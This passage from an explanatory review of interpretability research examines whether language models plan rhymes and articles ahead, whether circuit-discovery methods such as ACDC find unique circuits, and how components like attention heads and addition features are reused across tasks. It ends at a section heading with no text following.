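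Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require causal evidence for both forward and backward planning. Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model planned forward. It didn't plan backward, because it would have written "is" whatever the capital was. The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test of backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model's only reason to write "an" is that "accountant" comes next.

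### "Grab it" and "rabbit"

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Important parts of the attribution graph were at the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit," and these later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning jointly promoting "rabbit" at the last moment.

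The researchers tested the location by steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in the model's activations while it runs. At one position at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. That is expected for the suppressed features, because they are active only there. The result for the "green" feature is more informative because it shows that activating a word's feature at an arbitrary position is not enough to make the model end the line with that word.

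The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the comparison disappeared. Maar and colleagues recount that the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, without the injection, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "the peaceful night". With the "green" feature active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", changing the whole line to fit a word that doesn't rhyme with "light".

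The 70% figure describes how the model uses a planned word, not how often it plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. Replacing the whole activation at the line break would help distinguish these explanations, because that test doesn't depend on which features the transcoder has learned. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have run such tests on open models.

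### Where the rhyme is decodable and where it matters

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the rhyming word a model will later write from one activation *h*:

probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* and *b* are trained weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The researchers trained each probe on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200 others.

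If a model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break, a probe there should predict the rhyme more accurately than one at the first token of the second line, even though the latter is closer to the rhyme. It did in the largest model of each family. In the Gemma-3 models, the line break's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 at one billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

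As with bridge entities, a rhyme that researchers can decode may have no effect on what the model writes. Ma and Rui therefore patched activations between prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". A patch succeeded if the second line then rhymed with the other word. The table shows how often this happened in four of the models when they replaced the activations of all layers at one position:

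| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The probes detected the rhyme at the line break in both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing the activation there had almost no effect. Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B had what the researchers call a causally active planning site at the line break.

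Patching one layer at a time showed how this site forms. In Gemma-3-27B, patches at the last word stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Patches at the line break started working at about the same point and switched the rhyme in 63% of lines at layer 33. Path patching traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the last word to the line break. Changing only this route switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, while changing five random heads had no effect. These percentages are imprecise because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

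Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights and used a different intervention. They collected 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old one)

They then added this vector at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line made almost all the models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst to begin with. Adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

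The two studies therefore agree about Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma 2 models. However, Gemma3 27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word of the first line, so the information can also come from that word.

### A plan or a look back

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least one billion weights, while Ma and Rui found an active planning site at the line break in only one model. They disagree mainly about how to interpret an effect at the last word of the first line, and their measurements hardly conflict.

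Any method of rhyming with "fright" depends on that word. Patching its activation in the first layer or two is almost the same as typing a different word into the prompt, so even a model that doesn't plan ahead would change its rhyme. Steering at the last word usually worked best in early layers, so its effect there is weak evidence of planning. An effect at the line break is better evidence, because a line break has no sound of its own and the model must have moved the information there.

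Even if the model plans a rhyme, it may have stored only a sound, such as "-ight", and not a particular word, such as "night". Maar and colleagues tested this by steering two models toward "night" or "light" after a line that ended in "tight". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than the effect of steering between rhyme families. They suggest that planning for particular words may emerge only in larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" are more specific than anything they found.

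Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the Haiku experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Activating the features of a new rhyme worked at only one position, almost always the last token before the rhyming word. Doing so raised the new word's probability from almost nothing to 0.48 in one model and 0.85 in another. In most trials, random features also had their largest effect at that position, although the effect was far smaller. A peak at one position may therefore show only where an intervention has the most direct path to the output. A direct path can't explain the Haiku result, because the line break is several words before the rhyme.

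Jacopin also let the models write the whole line while he steered at the line break. The injected word usually became the first word of the line and left the rhyme unchanged. In a test without a transcoder, he replaced the line break's entire activation, at every layer, with the one from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. These small models may look back at the rhyme word when they need it. Jacopin describes his findings as a limit on how far the Haiku result generalizes, not a refutation.

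### Whether the rhyme shapes the line

Representing the rhyme early would help a model little unless it also chose the preceding words to lead up to that rhyme. To test for this backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second lines of couplets, removed the first lines and the final words, and had the model supply the final words again. One line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", which follows a line ending in "brick". Without the first line, the prompt no longer shows that the ending should rhyme with "brick". If the model still produces words that rhyme with "brick" more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the earlier words in the line must have prepared for the ending.

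All 23 models passed this test. Lines written under steering also led back to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led back to the original one. Steering had therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They used 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When they multiplied the activity of features for the original sound by −3 and features for a new sound by 7 at the end of the first line, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

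To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last words from both the original and the steered lines, then had the model complete each line while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the wording of the steered lines had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when completing those lines. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines.

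The difference between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test would detect even a small contribution. But their steering vectors may encode meaning as well as sound. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning, so a vector based on lines with such endings could shift the topic of the new line and make one of these words likely without any plan to rhyme.

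Both studies also suggest that the rhyme has most of its influence late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but affect the output only at certain positions, usually late in the second line. In four examples, patching these two heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering.

In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that detect when a line of poetry is about to end. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme's sound into the second. A few circuits also contained features for specific words, such as one that promotes "night" before the model writes "in the night". A model that retrieves its rhyme this late can prepare a short phrase but can't build the whole line around the word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by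 contrast, injecting the "green" feature changed the line from its first word onward.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found no sign of planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*). They looked for features that promote a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met all these conditions.

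Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last position, where cues for sound combined with cues for compulsion, such as "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this mechanism in Haiku. But the test detects only features that promote a particular word, so it could miss a plan that specified just a sound.

The same model does plan on some programming problems. In one, it has to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and its solution begins with "digits" because it is about to sort that list. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed an early feature for "sort", the model began its solution differently, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests. Planning therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

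### Planning one word ahead

The choice between "a" and "an" gives clearer evidence of backward planning, though only over one word. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always predicted "a", while the model with 14 billion weights correctly predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In that model, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases that models had got wrong. Both interventions became much weaker when the researchers blocked their effects on other features, so the planned word promotes "an" mainly through those other features rather than directly.

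Maar and colleagues found that steering toward a different answer changed the article in all 23 of their models. When they steered from "elephant" toward "whale", for example, "an" became less common and "a" more common. This is consistent with the failures of small Qwen-3 models, since steering can shift a model in the right direction even if the model gets the article wrong without help. The result is also weaker evidence of planning, because the two sets of questions they used to calculate a steering vector had answers that differed in article as well as noun, so the vector could contain a direct signal for "a" or "an".

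They tried to distinguish these possibilities in Gemma3 27B with questions about how many objects remain, where the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number. For one question with the answer 3, steering made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone could not have caused the wrong number. Across all test questions with the answer 3, however, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb in 53% of cases but never the number, as one would expect if the vector sometimes affected only the verb.

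Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn which words lead up to it, and these differ between articles and couplets. Ordinary training may do little to encourage this, because the model predicts each word of an existing text. The text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue a sentence it has set up badly. Training on a model's own outputs could encourage more planning. Instruction-tuned models did score higher than base models on most of the measures that Maar and colleagues used for rhyming, although this doesn't show which part of their training was responsible.

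### Search or association

Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidates active at the line break, "rabbit" and "habit". A search could produce this pattern by generating candidates, testing each one against the requirements and rejecting those that fail. Learned associations could also produce it, without testing anything. In that case, the sound of "grab it" would promote words with a similar ending, "carrot" would promote words connected with carrots, and the model would choose the word with the highest total.

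The following invented numbers show the difference:

| Candidate (invented values) | From the sound | From "carrot" | Sum | Sum if the "carrot" signal doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| habit | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| vegetable | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the model only adds up associations, a strong enough association with carrots will make it choose "vegetable" even though the word doesn't rhyme. A search that tests for rhyme would reject "vegetable" however strong the association was.

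The evidence leans toward association. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, the sound features activate the candidate words directly. When "rabbit" is suppressed, "habit" takes over, as would happen if the model summed the support for each word and chose the highest total. The injected "green" feature also controlled the end of the line despite breaking the rhyme, so no later test rejected it. The model could still have such a test, because the injection may have come after it or been strong enough to override it.

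The Qwen-3 models' errors also look more like the result of partial cues than of a strict test for rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that these models represent a rhyme's vowel and final consonant with separate features. The models' failed rhymes often match only the vowel, as in "craze" and "page". Counting such pairs as rhymes raises the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from about 60% to 80%. Poets use these near-rhymes too, so some of them may not be mistakes.

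A model could also combine the two methods, using associations to generate candidates and then testing them. This needn't be slow, because a transformer could test several candidates in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues did not try to distinguish these possibilities, but an experiment could. Researchers could activate a candidate that fits the topic but doesn't rhyme, early enough for later layers to reject it, and gradually increase its strength. If the model relies only on associations, it should choose this candidate once its total exceeds that of "rabbit". If it also tests candidates, later layers should suppress the non-rhyming one even when its total is higher. Ablating the components that suppress it should then lead the model to choose it, without changing which other candidates appear.

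## Repeated circuit discovery: whether a task has one circuit

Most of the circuits described so far come from a single search, in which researchers chose a method, ran it on one set of prompts and tested the circuit it returned. A high faithfulness score shows that this circuit can do the task, but not that a second search would return the same circuit or one that carries out the same procedure.

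### How automated discovery prunes a model

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for the name task by hand, which is too slow to repeat many times. Automated methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately.

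ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output:

1. Choose an edge, such as one from head 5.5 to head 8.6.
2. Replace the signal on that edge alone with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. If this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier removals still in place.

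Faster methods use gradients to estimate each edge's importance, as Marks and colleagues did for features, or train a mask that switches edges on and off.

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges, because earlier removals stay in place. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first. It then keeps the other, which is now necessary, so the circuit shows only one of the two routes.

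In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer of GPT-2 small. This order is arbitrary because the heads' numbers have no meaning. The resulting circuits for the name task had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

A language model has too many possible circuits to check them all, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search fully. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer on every input and, for each circuit, an average of 536 consistent ways to label its neurons with logical operations.

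One circuit can have two interpretations. In an invented example, a circuit has two neurons and outputs 1 if either neuron has an activity of 2.

| Inputs *a*, *b* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings of the neurons' activity fit all four rows, and they differ in which values count as "on". If a neuron is on only at 2, neuron 1 computes "*a* and not *b*", neuron 2 computes "*b* and not *a*", and the output is 1 if either is on. If a neuron is on at 1 or 2, neuron 1 computes "*a* or not *b*", neuron 2 computes "*b* or not *a*", and the output is 1 unless both are on.

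An intervention can show which reading is correct. In the run on 0, 1, a researcher could replace neuron 1's activity with its value from the run on 0, 0, raising it from 0 to 1. If the second reading were correct, the output would then become 0, because both neurons are on. But neuron 2 still has an activity of 2, so the output stays at 1, as the first reading predicts.

Swaps like this can leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms for "exclusive or" and searched their network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate results under every swap. They found matches for both algorithms, with 159 possible mappings onto the network in total. In a wider set of experiments, enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700.

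These results may not carry over to language models. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so few cases could rule out a wrong explanation. Networks that learned several logical operations at once also had fewer explanations, and a language model has to learn far more. But language models are also much larger, and larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

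### Two circuits for the name task

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask over the model's edges, then another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. For the name task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 in common. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence, even with all other edges set to zero. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

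When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though the model still contained all of the second circuit except the 96 shared edges. An independent second mechanism should have kept accuracy high, unless it depends heavily on those shared edges. These results give a reason to doubt the researchers' conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active in the normal model. Training a mask over thousands of edges may instead produce a combination of edges that works in isolation but that the model doesn't normally use.

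A much smaller circuit suggests how this could happen. It has only three edges, yet it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of any name they attend to. Since no edge reaches the head's queries or keys, it presumably attends to all earlier words equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more.

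If this explanation is right, the three edges in effect count names, whereas the full model relies mainly on the position of the repeated name. The full model also depends on these edges in some way. Removing any one made almost no difference, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%.

### Circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in what they compute. In their main task, a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should predict D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and took all the words in a prompt from one band, except in a fifth condition that mixed the bands. The copying rule was the same in all five conditions.

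They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined.

The circuits showed signs of specializing by band, but the differences between bands were small compared with the differences between repeated searches. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, and in the four larger models, rarer words produced larger circuits. But in Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, and only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band.

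To find out what the band-specific edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where they had found the added edges, and by 73 points on the others. In the smallest model, the gain on other conditions was 81% as large as the gain on the original one. In the rest, it was 93–97% as large. They call this phantom specialization because the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function.

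In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. One would expect this if parts of the task have several interchangeable connections and each search keeps a different selection of them.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which a cue determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or give a memorized answer. Separate ablations confirmed that, in six of the models, copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific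 to one rule did not help with the other. The transfer test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks that clearly have them.

Copying activations between bands also worked as well as copying them within a band. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, because the copying worked best in late layers, where the activations may already contain the answer.

### Agreement with common and rare nouns

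A smaller version of the experiment used subject–verb agreement, with a subject and a distractor from the same frequency band, one singular and the other plural. It produced another 75 circuits, which again differed in structure but mostly transferred. In the three bands that the researchers could match for word length, edges specific to one band helped in the other bands 94–99% as much as in their own. Edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

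Only Pythia-410M had a statistically reliable advantage on the original band, and it was just 1.9 percentage points. Rarer nouns did not consistently produce larger circuits, so that part of the copying result may not generalize.

These results suggest that the models process common and rare nouns with the same components. They don't rule out separate neurons for individual nouns inside those components, because ACDC treats each MLP as a single node. An ensemble of word-specific rules could therefore pass the transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for specialization at this finer level.

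### How the scoring method changes the result

Most circuit studies test a circuit by keeping whole components, even when the search selected only some of their edges. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and the search selects one of those edges. A test that keeps the whole head keeps all 50, and the other 49 can carry information that the circuit is supposed to leave out.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect using the edges common to all five conditions of the copying task. With only these edges, Pythia-1.4B answered about 12% of prompts correctly. Keeping every edge leaving the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. Keeping whole components can also hide differences between circuits, because two circuits with the same components but different edges get the same score.

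A circuit's faithfulness score, such as 0.87, also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined three published circuits, including the one for the name task, and found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation method often change the score significantly.

The ablation method also affects which circuit a search finds. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with ACDC, circuits for the name task averaged 353 edges when the replacement values came from another prompt and 2,195 when they were zero. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing some examples with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

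### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied many of these choices together. Mahale asks whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For that purpose, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions about the same model.

Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the name task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved. In the most common statement, early layers mattered most, and in the second most common, late layers did. Even when two circuits were the same size, the layer parts of their statements differed 27% of the time.

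Mahale also argues that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so phantom specialization can't explain the disagreement. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt's answer came out right or wrong 60% of the time. To correct for agreement by chance, Mahale used Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The result was 0.015.

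The low kappa is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and these were right about half the time. Circuits that do no better than guessing will have a kappa near 0 whatever mechanism they came from. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and still had a kappa below 0.05, so they made errors on different prompts. But circuits that leave out different parts of the same mechanism could also make different errors.

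A similar correction weakens one argument for a shared mechanism. In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts. But average accuracy in these models was 88–96%, so circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79–92%. The transfer of edges between bands is better evidence that these circuits share a mechanism, and Mahale has no comparable test.

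### Unique and transferable groups of neurons

A circuit's level of detail affects how stable it looks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of neurons. The component circuits were consistent across a task, but ablating them hurt performance on other tasks just as much. Ablating the neuron circuits mostly hurt performance on their own task, but few neurons recurred across that task's prompts.

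Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets. The main experiment used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer, called the bridge entity, is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activity at the last token with their activity from a simpler question asking for the main character. The model then preferred the bridge entity in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

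The smallest subset that switched the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it.

Two separate subsets are not necessarily two mechanisms, because the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the logit difference by 1. If the right answer leads by 5.5, any six neurons can switch it, and so can the other six. If it leads by 8.5, a subset needs nine neurons, so any two such subsets overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. However, Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results.

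The groups typically shifted the logit difference by more than 150% of the original lead on their own question, but by only 9–18% on other questions. They remained effective when their own question was rephrased. This specificity does not establish that the model has a separate rule for every question, because neurons that favor "Simba" over "Scar" just before the answer have to be specific to those words even if the earlier steps are general. Part of the effect was also disruption, since activity from an unrelated two-step question lowered the right answer's lead nearly to zero.

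A second experiment shows that transfer can be misleading. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for naming capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Yet replacing their activity with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about any particular capital.

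### One algorithm or several mechanisms

One sign of a heuristic ensemble is that different inputs trigger different components. This sign is less reliable because repeated ACDC searches can select different edges even for prompts of the same kind. A difference between circuits for two kinds of prompt is meaningful only if it exceeds the variation between repeated searches and affects what the circuits can do. The prompt families that Franco and colleagues found in the name task also need to be tested for such a functional difference.

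Different circuits may be one algorithm that researchers have found in several ways, or they may be several mechanisms that work together. Three tests can help distinguish these possibilities:

| Test | One algorithm | Several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other | Both circuits still work | A circuit fails on prompts that its mechanism doesn't handle |
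| Copy an intermediate result from one circuit into the other | The answer changes as the later steps dictate | The copied result has no orderly effect |
| Use prompts for which the proposed mechanisms predict different answers | The circuits give the same answers | The circuits give different answers |

The tests work best together, because two mechanisms that both handle every prompt would pass the first test, and so would neurons that only supply a constant signal.

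None of the three shows whether the full model normally uses both circuits. To find out, researchers would have to ablate the edges specific to each circuit in the full model, first separately and then together. If accuracy holds when either set is removed but collapses when both are, the model has parallel routes. Swapping intermediate results would then show whether those routes carry out the same step. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish whether the Pythia models have independent pathways.

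Some of the evidence for algorithms doesn't depend on finding a unique circuit. Wang and colleagues reversed the position and token signals in GPT-2 small, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà reversed the number signal in Gemma 2B, both with the rest of the model still running. The answers changed as they would if the model were following an algorithm, regardless of which edges carried the signals onward.

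The name-task prompts that mention "Mary" three times and "John" twice would be a good test of Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit. If the circuit counts names and picks the one mentioned less often, it should choose "John", but the full model still prefers "Mary" on average. That result would mean the circuit matches the model on the original sentences but uses a different procedure.

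## From selected prompts to open-ended text

Researchers rarely chose the prompts used to find these circuits at random. Wang and colleagues chose the name task because they wanted one that a readable algorithm could solve. Their result shows that GPT-2 small handles one such task in a fairly readable way, but it doesn't show how often ordinary text involves similar tasks.

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku added a second filter by highlighting cases where its method succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the highlighted cases "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts, and say that the limits of their tools undoubtedly bias the sample. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

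The one-in-four success rate doesn't estimate how often the method would work on ordinary text, because the researchers also chose which prompts to try. The failures don't show that Haiku relies on heuristics for the other three quarters. A graph can fail because the important step happens in attention, which the method holds fixed. For example, when Haiku gives the opposite of "small", features for antonyms seem to influence the answer by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph can't show.

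### Shared heads in two tasks

If a model had a separate circuit for every task, a full catalog of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) raise this worry in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and test it in GPT-2 medium by comparing the name task with one about colored objects. Along with one solved example, a typical colored-objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil.

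GPT-2 medium preferred the right name in all 1,000 sentences of the name task. In the color task, it always answered with one of the three listed colors, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find the most important heads for each task. Of the 32 heads they found, 25 (78%) were in both circuits, four were only in the name task's circuit, and three were only in the color task's. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and late mover heads copy a word from the prompt.

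The circuits differ in the middle. In the name task, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. In the color task, three other heads pass the mover heads information about which object the question refers to. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing among three colors.

The inhibition heads were also active in the color task, but they spread their attention over all the colors and did not help. The researchers forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colors. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

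Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because this head directly suppresses the wrong colors. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. This result is more informative because the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colors, as expected from the name-task circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads thus works for colors as well as names. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could solve the task this way by itself, since the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colors the heads should suppress.

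They also chose the color task because they expected it to need a similar procedure. Completing a range of years is a less similar task and relies mostly on MLPs. Of the 18 components in its circuit, only three are also in the name circuit and only four in the color circuit. Recalling capital cities is an intermediate case. One of the heads that extract the capital, 19.15, also copies names and colors.

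Some of this sharing may be limited to the last step, because the name and color tasks both end with copying a word from the prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison of symbolic and natural-language prompts. Both require a yes-or-no answer, so heads that matter for both might only process that answer. The paper advises against assuming that reuse will either occur or fail in a new setting.

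### Adding 36 and 59

Part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit is also active in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, two paths work in parallel. One estimates the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

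Together, the paths favor 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92. The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so it only has to be less than five away from the true sum. Neither path has to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a lookup table. It is a heuristic in the sense used so far, much like the digit-pattern neurons in Llama3-8B. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, only 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, and for those the feature supplies only the last digit of the answer.

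Yet the same feature is active in citations of scientific papers. One citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five features also found in plain addition, along with features for the journal's founding year. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 ending in 8.

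The feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement starts at minute 6, the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and Haiku predicts that this one ends at minute 45. The only evidence in this case is that the feature is active at the right place. It is still unexplained how Haiku recognizes that a citation or a table calls for addition, and which numbers to add.

A rule can therefore be narrow in the numbers it covers but general in the contexts where it works. There are 55 pairs of final digits, ignoring order. A model with a rule for each pair could find the last digit of any sum, and one short description would generate all 55 rules. By the criterion proposed for Othello, a table of these rules would count as a step in an algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku has memorized this table, but a graph for one sum shows only the entries used for that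 sum. The transcoder may also have split a smoother representation into these entries.

The result of a lookup can also be used in different ways. Haiku correctly evaluates (4 + 5) * 3 as 27. In the graph, features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering "9", but they also feed into the multiplication when other features indicate that another step follows. This resembles a subroutine whose result a program can either print or use in a later step.

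### What Haiku says about its method

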